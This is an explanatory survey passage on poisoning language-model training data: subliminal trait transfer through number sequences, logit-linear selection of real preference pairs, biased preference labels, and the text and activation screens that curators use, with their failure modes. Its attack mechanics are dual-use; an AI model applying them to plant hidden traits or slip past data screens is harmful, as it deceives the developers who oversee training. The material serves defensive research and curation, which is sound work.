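Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single training step, assuming that teacher and student start from the same weights. The teacher takes one small step that reduces its error on the trait, changing its weights by a vector δ. For a given input, let J be the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then change by about Jδ.

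The student, still at the starting weights, takes one step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If it measures the mismatch by squared error, its weights change by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two changes is

δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher. If the teacher's outputs on an input have changed at all, whatever the input is about, the overlap is positive, and a small enough step also reduces the student's error on the trait.

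Suppose a model has two weights and one output, δ is (1, 0.5) and J is (0.2, −0.1). The teacher's output rises by 0.2 − 0.05, or 0.15. With η set to 1, the student's step is 0.15 times J, or (0.03, −0.015). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the overlap between the step and δ is still positive, at 0.03 − 0.0075 = 0.0225, which is 0.15 squared. Suppose another student starts from different weights, where J is (−0.2, 0.1). To raise its output by the same amount, it steps in the opposite direction to the first student and the overlap is −0.0225, so the guarantee depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights.

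The theorem covers much less than the experiments do. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as applying near the starting point, with no guarantee for later steps once the teacher has moved far away. In the number experiments, the teacher usually has a system prompt rather than altered weights, and the student takes hundreds of steps.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tracked the overlap through a whole training run on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The teacher learned to read digits through ten outputs, one for each digit, and had three extra outputs with no meaning. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to copy those three extra outputs on images of random noise. It never saw a digit in training, but over 100 runs it identified 55% of test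 digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

In 78% of its steps, the student's movement overlapped positively with the direction that improves digit reading. The overlap averaged only 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student still copied the extra outputs as well as before. A training method that keeps the student near its starting behaviour early in training reduced accuracy only to 49%. In this small network, a very small part of each step therefore accounts for the whole effect.

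### Scoring examples by their push

Subliminal learning needs a teacher to write the data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that an attacker can get a similar result from data that already exists, by choosing which part of it to keep. Their method, logit-linear selection, starts with an ordinary preference dataset and a system prompt that describes the desired trait. It gives each preference pair a score:

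w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

Here p is the user's prompt, r⁺ the preferred response, r⁻ the rejected response and s the trait prompt. P(r | p, s) is the probability that a scoring model gives the whole response r with the trait prompt, and P(r | p) is the probability without it. The first bracket measures how strongly the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one with the trait prompt, and the second measures the same without it, so the score w measures how far the trait prompt shifts the model towards the preferred response.

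Suppose the trait is a love of owls, and the pair answers a question about cleaning a cast-iron pan. The preferred response recommends coarse salt and the rejected one mild soap. The figures below are invented.

| | log P of the salt answer | log P of the soap answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the owl prompt | −42.2 | −41.3 | −0.9 |
| Without it | −41.0 | −39.5 | −1.5 |

The score is −0.9 − (−1.5) = 0.6. The owl prompt makes both answers less likely, and the soap answer is more likely than the salt answer with or without it. But the prompt multiplies the odds of salt over soap by e^0.6, or about 1.8. An attacker would count this pair as leaning towards owls, although a reader would see two reasonable ways to clean a pan.

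Researchers adjust the score for response length, keep the highest-scoring pairs, and train a student model on them without the trait prompt.

### How small pushes add up

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect with a hypothesis about log probabilities. They propose that each system prompt s corresponds to a vector φ(s), and each prompt with its response to a vector ψ(p, r), such that

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

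In the "log-linear" part of the account, vectors of roughly 10,000 numbers give a good approximation of system prompts and responses, even though the number of possible ones is astronomical. The vector v = φ(s) − φ(∅) represents the effect of the trait prompt, where ∅ is an empty system prompt. The vector u = ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻) represents a preference pair, and the pair's score w is approximately v · u.

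In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes on the same work, Shetty, Syla and Li (2026) also assume that fine-tuning hardly changes the ψ vectors and mainly moves φ(∅), the model's default position, in the direction of the summed pushes. If that sum points partly along v, the trained model behaves somewhat as if it had been given the trait prompt.

An example with invented numbers shows how the sum of many pushes can point along the trait direction v even when no single push noticeably does. Suppose each pair gives a push of length 1 in a 10,000-dimensional space, and pushes from unselected pairs point in random directions. The part of each push that lies along v is then typically about 0.01 in size, and it is negative as often as positive. Over 10,000 unselected pairs, these parts mostly cancel. Their sum grows only with the square root of the number of pairs, so it is typically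 about 0.01 × 100, or 1.

Now suppose the attacker scores 20,000 pairs and keeps the 10,000 or so with positive scores. Each contributes about 0.008 on average along the trait direction, and because none cancels another, they add up to about 80. The total in each of the other 9,999 directions is still only about 1, and the combined length across all of them is about 100. The trait therefore makes up a large part of the sum, even though it was less than 1% of a typical push.

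The same arithmetic may explain why the share of poisoned data matters for these signals, even though a fixed number of examples can plant a rare trigger. If a developer mixes the 10,000 selected pairs with 990,000 unselected ones, the total along the trait direction stays near 80, but the combined length across all other directions grows to about 1,000, so the trait becomes a small part of the sum.

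Real data is less random than this. Aden-Ali and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning sets are often less diverse and lean towards a particular behaviour, which can make selection less effective. They consider preference data better suited to selection because its examples push the model in more varied directions.

The account also applies to the number experiments. When a teacher writes under a trait prompt, its answers are, on average, more probable with the prompt than without it, as with any prompt that changes the teacher's output. Sampling from the teacher therefore produces a dataset that leans towards the trait, much as selection does.

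### Transfer to other models

If different models share roughly the same ψ vectors, pairs selected with one model should also affect another. Aden-Ali and colleagues found this effect across model families, for traits including a fondness for an animal, the persona of an evil ruler, and answering in a foreign language that never appears in the selected data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which is mainly about recovering a hidden trait from the data, confirms that training on selected pairs strengthens the trait more than training on a random subset.

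Number sequences transfer a preference between different models much less easily. Feng and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the same million sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

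An attacker who selects real text therefore doesn't need to know which model the victim will train, while one who relies on numbers largely does. Generated text can also work across model families, as it does in Phantom Transfer, an attack that hides a preference in filtered answers to ordinary instructions.

### Signals in the labels alone

An attacker may not need to choose the texts. In Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, a student model with no special trait writes five number sequences for each prompt. A judge, another copy of the same model with a system prompt about loving an animal, then ranks them using the same idea as the log-linear score. The sequence whose probability the system prompt raises most becomes the preferred response, and the lowest-ranked one becomes the rejected response.

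The researchers trained one student on these labels and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. They compared each with a control on multiple-choice questions about favourite animals. When the target was lions, the first student gave it a higher probability than the control did on 96% of questions, and the reversed student did so on only 4%. The figures for cats were 80% and 2%. The method failed for pandas, with the first student giving the target a higher probability than the control did on only 44% of questions.

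Since the two students were trained on identical texts, the difference for lions and cats came from the labels. Magistrali and colleagues describe this as sending one bit per example, which slightly understates the amount of information sent, because the judge also chose which two of the five sequences to include.

The attack became weak and unreliable when the judge had to state its preference in words instead of having the researchers read its probabilities. The trained student often moved in the wrong direction. An ordinary AI judge with a hidden bias would probably transmit little of it this way. But a malicious label supplier could compute the probabilities directly, and nobody can check whether a preference between two lists of random numbers is accurate.

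### What the student learns

Researchers have proposed several explanations of how number sequences carry a trait. Early on, Zur and colleagues suggested that making a word such as "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely, because a model has too few internal dimensions to keep all its tokens separate. Schrodi and colleagues then showed that the trait still passes to a model when the training data excludes those numbers.

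Schrodi and colleagues explain the effect through "divergence tokens", which Morgulis and Hewitt describe as the points in a sequence where teachers with different traits would continue differently. At most points, the prompt and the preceding text largely determine what comes next. Occasionally two numbers are almost equally likely, and the trait prompt determines which one the teacher produces. Nief and colleagues report that the trait disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues left these tokens out of the training loss.

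In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside the student. A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. The team measured the average difference between the teacher's activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral one. During fine-tuning, the student's activations shifted in a direction that closely matched this difference.

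They also tested whether this vector causes the effect. When they removed it from the teacher while the teacher was writing, the numbers passed on almost none of the trait. When they added it to a teacher without any trait prompt, the numbers did pass on the trait. Undoing the trained student's change along the matching direction removed more than half of the trait, so the vector explains most of the effect but not all of it.

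These findings fit together, because the divergence tokens carry the signal and the student learns the steering vector from them. The vector would also explain why numbers transmit a trait best between copies of one model. According to Blank and colleagues, the vector changes both the meaning of what the model writes and details peculiar to that model. Filtering the numbers removes the changes in meaning but leaves the peculiar details, which another model cannot link to the trait.

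Blank and colleagues also predicted which traits would pass, by adding the vector for each of 16 animals to the original model and checking whether its preferences changed. The predictions were fairly good. For four animals the vector had no effect, and the students didn't acquire those preferences either. Feng and colleagues later got two of the four, the preferences for frogs and rabbits, to pass strongly in the same model by adjusting the training, though with only one run for each. A trait's failure to pass in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that it can't pass.

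A student may also pick up a trait related to the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers with one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals, then measured the change in every candidate answer. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For instance, a teacher that liked emerald made its student favour green more than emerald.

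### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is largely a side effect of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small added set of weights, where full fine-tuning trains them all. For each original matrix W₀, the addition is a product of two narrow matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank, and α sets the size of the change. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can have. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, but at rank 8, B and A together have only 64,000.

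Nief and colleagues found that the effect rose with rank and then fell. Transfer of a preference for cats peaked at rank 8 and of one for eagles at rank 64, while full fine-tuning transferred neither. Blank and colleagues also saw no effect with full fine-tuning. These results alone would suggest that a developer could avoid the problem by training all the weights.

Morgulis and Hewitt disagreed because they had obtained the effect with full fine-tuning, though with a stronger signal. They added a steering vector to the teacher instead of giving it a trait prompt. This method also worked on models where the usual version had failed, and could raise the probability of whole false statements, not only single words.

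Feng and colleagues replied more directly in November. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the rise and fall disappeared, and the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, the fully fine-tuned student and students at every rank acquired the preference strongly.

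The extra data had to be new, as training high-rank students 40 times on the same 10,000 sequences worked less well than training them twice on 25,800 different ones. Other kinds of regularisation (training choices that favour simple or small changes to a model) had a similar effect to low rank. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 sequences never named cats, but with a penalty on large weights it named them about 80% of the time.

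Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for an animal is a simple change that helps the student predict all the teacher's sequences. A student with plenty of capacity and little data can memorise the sequences instead. Regularisation and new data both make memorising harder. Developers often use regularisation to prevent unintended effects of fine-tuning, but here it strengthened one.

The same result mostly held for logit-linear selection, where low-rank students acquired an owl preference more strongly than fully fine-tuned ones. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model increased the effect up to a point, and with a weak penalty the students barely acquired the preference. Sun and colleagues' poisoned poems also worked far better with LoRA, so full fine-tuning may also protect against other kinds of planted pattern, although it only weakens the attack.

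Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that passed on the trait most strongly, so their results show what is possible rather than what is typical. A developer would normally choose the rate that gives the best predictions on examples held back from training. When Feng and colleagues did that, low-rank students still acquired preferences for cats and dolphins, but students of all ranks barely acquired preferences for owls and dogs.

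Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. Under the same system prompt, up to 98% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. The rate was at most 13% with no system prompt and about 1% with Qwen's usual one, compared with 9% before training. The system prompt had become an unintended trigger, so testing the model without it could miss the effect.

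### Genuine examples in a harmful selection

Logit-linear selection chooses which examples to keep without changing any of them. Suppose a supplier takes a public collection of questions, answers and votes, keeps the pairs that lean towards some trait, and delivers them as a smaller, tidier dataset. The questions, answers and votes are all real and unaltered, so a curator who traced each record back to the original site would find a perfect match. This is a worked-out case of poisoning by deletion, which Fendley and colleagues called understudied.

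A curator who receives only part of a larger collection therefore needs to know how the supplier chose it. The safest course is to obtain the full collection and draw a new sample. If the supplier gives a reason for the selection, such as removing short answers, the curator can apply the same rule to the full collection and check whether the same examples remain.

A curator who guesses the trait can also use the selection score to detect that data was selected for it. Feng and colleagues scored four public preference collections for a love of owls, and between 42% and 48% of the pairs had positive scores. In a random sample of 10,000 pairs from a collection where the share is 48%, about 4,800 would be positive, give or take 100. In a batch that an attacker had selected for owls, nearly all would be. Even if only a tenth of the batch were selected this way, about 5,300 would be positive, far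 outside the normal range. The test requires the curator to think of owls, or something close to them, and to have a clean reference for comparison.

Curators can do a trial training run without first guessing the trait, but the run can easily miss it. Feng and colleagues advise auditors to consider how a developer will use the data, because the same examples can have little effect under one training method and a strong effect under another. A curator who tests a batch with full fine-tuning on a small sample might clear data that would plant a trait in a model trained with LoRA on the whole set. The trial should also use the finished model's system prompt, and it should test more than direct questions. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

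## Screening the text itself

A curator can screen a batch using only its text, before any trial training run. Four methods are common, and all of them depend on the poison leaving visible signs in the text.

| Screen | Input | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate removal | The batch | How much of their wording two texts share | Groups of copies, usually cut to one each | Separately written texts that share only a short phrase |
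| Frequency comparison | The batch and a clean reference | How much more common each word or phrase is in the batch | A ranked list of words, with the examples that contain them | Triggers made of ordinary words |
| Perplexity | One text at a time | How badly a language model predicts the text, with or without a given word | A score for each text or word | Fluent triggers |
| Judge model | One text, or a sample of the batch, plus instructions | The model's own reading | A verdict, often with a reason | Poison that looks acceptable in each example |

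### Near-duplicates

Curators remove duplicates mainly because repeated text encourages a model to memorise it. A program first computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each text and discards exact matches. To find texts that differ slightly, many pipelines use a method called MinHash. It treats each text as a set of overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity of texts A and B is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two together:

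J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A million texts make about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare directly. Instead, the program applies a hash function to every run in a text and keeps only the lowest value. Two texts have the same lowest value with probability J, so the share of matching values across a hundred or so hash functions is a good estimate of J. The program can then look up likely matches instead of comparing every pair. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) checks these candidates again by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) instead compares vectors from a sentence encoder, a model that places texts with similar meanings close together, which can also catch reworded copies. Together with exact matching, this removed 11.6% of the tokens in its pretraining pool.

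If an attacker copies one poisoned conversation 50 times, deduplication leaves a single copy, which is too few for any of the triggers that Souly and colleagues tested. Fifty separately written conversations with the same trigger will usually all survive. Two 300-word conversations that have only a ten-word phrase in common share 6 of 586 five-word runs, so J is about 0.01. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025), which studies harmless marker texts, also reports that filters that compare whole documents are poor at finding short insertions.

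Deduplication can also destroy evidence, because a curator who sees only one copy cannot tell that there were 50. The software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of Portuguese web text, has an option to keep every copy and record which group of duplicates it belongs to and the group's size. A curator looking for poison should keep this record even if only one copy goes into training.

### Words that are too common

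An attacker who repeats a trigger makes it more common in the batch than in ordinary conversations. To measure this, the curator can give each word or phrase w a score:

R(w) = [n_batch(w) / N_batch] / [max(n_ref(w), 1) / N_ref]

Here n is the number of conversations that contain w, and N is the total number of conversations in the batch or the clean reference. If a word is missing from the reference, counting it as if it appeared once avoids division by zero.

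Suppose a rare string appears in 20 of the 2,000 conversations in a batch and in none of the 10,000 in the reference. Its rate in the batch is 0.01 and its reference rate counts as 0.0001, so it scores 100. The word "recipe" appears in 60 of the batch conversations and 250 of the reference ones, so it scores 1.2. A misspelling that occurs once in the batch and never in the reference scores 5. There may be thousands of these, so the curator needs a threshold well above 5.

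The rare string would easily exceed such a threshold, but so would some harmless words. If 12 conversations mention a phone that went on sale after the reference conversations took place, its name scores 60. The curator has to read the conversations to tell a trigger from a harmless word. Questions about a phone will have varied answers, while the 20 conversations with the trigger would probably share an odd response.

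The ratio works poorly for triggers that are ordinary words. Suppose the attacker uses a first name that appears in 40 of the reference conversations. About 8 conversations in the batch would contain it anyway, and 20 poisoned ones bring the total to 28. The name scores only 3.5, less than the misspelling. A significance test would rank it much higher, because the chance of seeing 28 or more when expecting 8 is about 3 in 100 million. But that figure assumes the conversations are independent, and real ones come in related groups. A hundred conversations from one cookery forum would make many harmless words look just as improbable.

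Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested a similar ratio of word counts. They used Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers, as their reference, and set the threshold to flag 5% of another public set. In a batch whose trigger was an invented word, the screen flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones. It flagged 3.6% of the examples in a clean dataset of short answers.

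They also tried a version that compares the attacked dataset with a clean copy, which a real curator would rarely have. It found all the examples in a dataset of facts about Hitler that leads a model to adopt his persona, but none of those in a dataset about Israeli dishes. It was also almost useless against the diffuse signal that *Phantom Transfer* is named after.

A curator can look for repeated responses as well as repeated triggers. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) starts with examples already under suspicion. It turns each response into a list of word counts, giving more weight to words that few responses contain, and sorts the responses into at most ten clusters. Poisoned responses tend to resemble one another, so the method treats the loosest cluster as clean and the others as poisoned. This suits attacks with a fixed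 output, but the method can mistake clean responses for poisoned ones, because polite refusals or answers to simple sums may also form tight clusters.

### Perplexity and the word-deletion test

Perplexity needs no clean reference, only a language model to score the text. For a text of n tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. The simplest screen removes the examples with the highest perplexity, on the assumption that an inserted trigger makes text less natural.

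ONION is a more precise version that scores single words. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, designed it to clean the inputs of a model already in use, but the same score can flag training examples. The program computes the perplexity p₀ of the whole text, deletes the i-th word, and computes the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The word's suspicion score is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

A large positive score means the text reads much more naturally without the word. In one film review, a meaningless two-letter trigger scored 149, but the word "soccer" scored 87 in a review without a trigger, because "soccer action" is an unusual phrase in film reviews.

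In short film reviews poisoned with rare-word triggers, ONION removed about 76% of the trigger words, and 56% of the words it removed were triggers. Across the attacks and datasets that Qi and colleagues tested, it lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points. They warned that it would struggle with triggers that fit their context or consist of a sentence structure instead of an inserted word.

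Long messages are another problem for curators of conversations, because perplexity averages over the whole text and a single trigger changes it less. Suppose a model gives each ordinary word a probability of 0.1 and an inserted trigger a probability of one in a million, and deleting the trigger doesn't change the other words' probabilities. The trigger's score is about 18 in a sentence with ten ordinary words, but about 0.4 in a message with 300. The program also has to score the longer message 302 times, once whole and once without each word, which helps explain why Tong and colleagues found the method too slow for cleaning training data.

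ONION does badly against fluent triggers. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tests it with a threshold that flags about 5% of clean examples.

| Kind of trigger | Dataset | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | News topics | 50.5% | 5.3% |
| Inserted words | Question types | 52.4% | 5.8% |
| Inserted words | Alpaca instructions | 9.7% | 4.4% |
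| A fixed phrase | News topics | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| A sentence structure | Question types | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| An emotional style | Alpaca instructions | 3.5% | 4.4% |

For the last three rows, the screen is no better than picking examples at random. Deleting one word from a fluent phrase leaves the rest in place and may make the text less natural. An emotional style has no single word to delete. *BackdoorLLM*, a widely used benchmark of attacks and defences for language models, does not include ONION among the seven defences it tests.

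Poisoned text can have lower whole-text perplexity than clean text, so a filter that flags high perplexity can miss it. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to score poisoned prompts from three datasets. In all three, the poisoned prompts had a lower median perplexity than the clean ones. Flagging the prompts with the highest perplexity, while limiting false positives to 5% of clean prompts, caught 2.8% of the poisoned prompts in one dataset and none in the other two. A newer scoring model may not help. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) also reports lower perplexity for poisoned text, for a different attack, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

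Wu and colleagues suggest that flagging prompts with unusually low perplexity might work better. In two of their datasets, a random clean prompt had a higher perplexity than a random poisoned one more than 90% of the time. But a curator wouldn't know beforehand whether to check the highest or lowest scores, and many clean prompts, such as stock requests for a summary, are also very predictable.

### Language models as judges

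A judge model can detect problems that counts and probabilities miss, such as an answer that doesn't fit its question. In the simplest setup, it checks one example at a time. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, used GPT-4 this way to identify inputs that contained a trigger. GPT-4 performed poorly when the planted behaviour was a refusal. A single refusal is weak evidence of poisoning, because chat models that haven't been poisoned also sometimes refuse harmless requests.

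A judge that screens examples one at a time also can't detect repetition across them, so Draganov and colleagues added a preliminary step. Their judge, GPT-5.1-mini, first read about 1,000 examples from the batch and listed suspicious themes, then checked every example against that list. On the batch with the invented trigger word, it flagged all the poisoned examples and 6.0% of the clean ones. Some of those clean examples contained misaligned answers without the trigger, so a curator might want to remove them anyway. On the clean dataset of short answers, it flagged 7.8%.

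The preliminary step works only if the sample contains enough poisoned conversations to suggest a theme. In a batch of 2,000 conversations with 20 poisoned ones, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 10. In a batch of 52,000 with 100 poisoned ones, a sample of the same size would contain about 2 on average, with a 14% chance of containing none and only a 30% chance of containing at least three. A curator could draw several samples, or fill one with examples that a frequency screen has ranked highly.

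Judges do much better when they are given a description of the attack. With a full description, the judge found every poisoned example in both the Hitler and the Israeli-dishes datasets, with almost no false alarms. In another test, a GPT-5 judge given the codebook correctly separated 1,035 answers that carried a hidden code from 1,035 ordinary ones. These results are useful to a curator who already suspects a particular attack, but they are little evidence that a judge could find an unknown one.

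A judge can also be part of a wider investigation. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent that inspects the fine-tuning dataset, questions the model before and after training, and assigns a risk level to the fine-tuning job as a whole.

Cost limits how much data a judge model can screen. *ToxScreen* (2026), which covers methods for detecting poisoned models, rejects a Claude judge as too expensive because it would need a separate call for each of roughly 24,000 candidates, and uses a small Llama model instead. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project on Portuguese language models, used a 32-billion-parameter judge to rate only a sample of 700,000 documents for educational quality and toxicity.

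A company could afford more. If a judge costs $1 per million tokens and each conversation takes 800 tokens, including instructions, reading a million conversations costs about $800. Reading a pretraining corpus of three trillion tokens would cost at least $3 million. For conversational data, human review probably costs more than the judge, since a 6% false positive rate would wrongly flag 60,000 conversations per million.

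### What curators document

Developers of open models publish much more about their data than most companies do. One example is Tülu 3, a set of open models and training data from the Allen Institute for AI. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that the developers collected 23.3 million candidate prompts from more than 20 sources and ended up with 939,344 fine-tuning examples. Strangers wrote part of this data, since the sources include OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote, and WildChat, a collection of logged chats with the public. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists diversity, quality and clear provenance as the criteria for choosing prompts. The developers also removed prompts that overlapped with their tests, a step called decontamination.

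*Olmo 3* (2025) describes filters with similar aims for the conversational data behind its reasoning model. They exclude data with unsuitable licences, cut-off answers, and answers that fail accuracy checks in areas such as code and maths. Each stage removed at most 1% of most sources. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier OLMo pretraining corpus, lists filters for language, quality, toxicity and personal information, along with deduplication and decontamination.

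None of these steps tests for deliberate poisoning. The provenance criterion comes closest, because a curator can at least use it to find out whom to ask about a suspicious example. Developers may run security checks they don't publish, so the lack of documentation doesn't prove that nobody checks for poisoning.

The quality filters used for Olmo 3's pretraining corpus discard most web pages, almost regardless of whether the comments on them are poisoned. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested these filters in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* by replacing readers' comments on saved web pages with short adversarial questions and answers. Of the pages whose adversarial comments survived text extraction, 5.5% passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments. Deduplication made no difference. Graf and colleagues estimate that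 0.13% of attempts on randomly chosen pages would reach the final corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

Decontamination is no better as a defence, because it targets leaked test questions, which a poisoned example need not resemble. It usually looks for shared runs of 13 tokens. MobileLLM-R2's developers removed any document that shared one such run with a test question, while Beam's removed only those that shared at least 30% of a test item's runs. Wu and colleagues studied what happens when developers use a language model to rewrite a poisoned benchmark's questions as new training examples. Rewriting removed nearly all triggers made of rare tokens or invisible characters. Triggers based on a subject or on the format of the answer options almost always survived both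 the rewriting and a later step that removed examples too similar to the originals. Models trained on the remaining data showed the planted behaviour on at least 90% of test prompts with the trigger.

The poisoned data also raised benchmark scores in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario that Wu and colleagues tested, which gives developers a reason to adopt it. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026), for instance, describes a post-training collection built from the top datasets on a public leaderboard. Its developers relied on the ranking for basic quality control and added only exact deduplication and decontamination. A poisoned dataset that improved scores could be included in such a collection, and neither deduplication nor decontamination would be likely to remove the poison.

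## Screening by a model's internal representations

A poisoned example that passes every text filter may still stand out inside a model trained on it. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The list from a later layer serves as the model's representation of the text, and texts that the model treats alike tend to have similar representations.

A model that has learned a trigger is likely to represent it strongly. Suppose someone marks photographs of aeroplanes with a small pattern, labels them "bird" and adds them to a set of bird pictures. A network trained on this set can recognise the real birds by their beaks and feathers, but it can fit the false labels only by detecting the pattern. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) argues that this difference should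 be visible in the activations, even though the network gives both groups the same label. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) argues that training should also amplify the pattern's signal, because the pattern alone predicts the label so well. When Tran, Li and Mądry searched the raw pixels for the poison, ordinary variation between images hid it.

### Spectral signatures

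Tran, Li and Mądry's screen finds the direction in which the representations vary most, on the assumption that the poison causes much of that variation:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Collect the representation rᵢ of every example with a given label.
3. Subtract the mean r̄ of these vectors from each of them.
4. Find v, the vector of length 1 that points in the direction of greatest variance.
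5. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)².
6. Remove the highest scorers, taking 1.5 times as many as the largest number that could plausibly be poisoned.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, then train a new model from scratch on what remains.

This works if the poison lies far enough from the clean data. Let ε be the share of poisoned examples with a given label, μ_c and μ_p the mean representations of the clean and poisoned examples, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two groups if

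‖μ_c − μ_p‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

With 5% poison, the right-hand side is 120σ², so the means must be about 11σ apart. With 1% poison, it is 600σ², and they must be about 24.5σ apart. If the condition holds, some cut-off on the score flags less than a fraction ε of the clean examples and misses less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones. In a class of 10,000 examples with 5% poison, that means flagging fewer than 475 clean examples and missing fewer than 25 poisoned ones.

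A smaller group of poisoned examples adds less variance, so its mean must be farther from the clean mean for the group to be detected. If a fraction ε of the examples is poisoned, the poison adds ε(1 − ε) times the squared distance between the means. At a distance of 11σ, 5% poison adds about 5.7σ², well above the clean data's variance in any direction, while 1% poison adds only about 1.2σ², which ordinary variation could mask.

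The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible constant. Still, the required distance grows as the poisoned fraction ε shrinks, which is a problem for curators of large datasets. With 100 poisoned examples among 100,000, the required distance is about 77σ. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data hardly changes how many poisoned examples an attack needs, so a larger dataset makes this screen less reliable without making the attack much harder.

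The original tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with 5,000 training examples in each of ten classes. Tran and colleagues added 500 marked, mislabeled images to one class. Networks trained on this data misclassified about 90% to 99.9% of marked test images. The screen missed at most 7 of the 500 poisoned images, and after retraining the error rate was no more than one percentage point above that of a network trained on clean data.

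### Three variations

Activation clustering, proposed by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, looks for groups instead of a single direction. It compresses the representations in each class to a few dimensions and divides them into two clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and recalculates the centres. But k-means produces two clusters even when there is no poison, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, so the curator still has to decide whether one of them is suspicious.

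Chen and colleagues suggest three ways to decide whether a cluster is poisoned. The simplest is to compare cluster sizes, since clean classes tended to split roughly in half while poison formed a small cluster. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters describe the data. In their tests, a score above 0.10 to 0.15 suggested poisoning. The third, which takes the most computation, is to train a new model without the suspicious cluster and have it classify the removed examples. If it assigns most of them to one other class, their labels were probably false. Clustering also worked in a small test on film reviews, where the poisoned examples were positive reviews with a fixed signature at the end and a "negative" label.

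SPECTRE handles clean data that varies more in some directions than in others. Suppose clean representations have a variance of 100 in direction A, perhaps because the photographs differ in brightness, and 1 in direction B. If 1% of the examples are poisoned and lie 30 units away in direction B, they raise the variance there to about 10. The spectral signature method would still choose direction A, which has the higher variance, and miss the poisoned examples.

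*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) first rescales the data so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. Direction A then has a variance of 1 and direction B still has about 10, so the poison determines the direction of greatest variance. Since nobody knows which examples are clean, SPECTRE estimates their mean and covariance with robust statistics, which a small share of corrupted data can't distort much. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that ordinary whitening would include the poison's variance and reduce both directions to 1, so the poison would no longer stand out. Even with robust estimates, SPECTRE gave inconsistent results across image datasets in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023).

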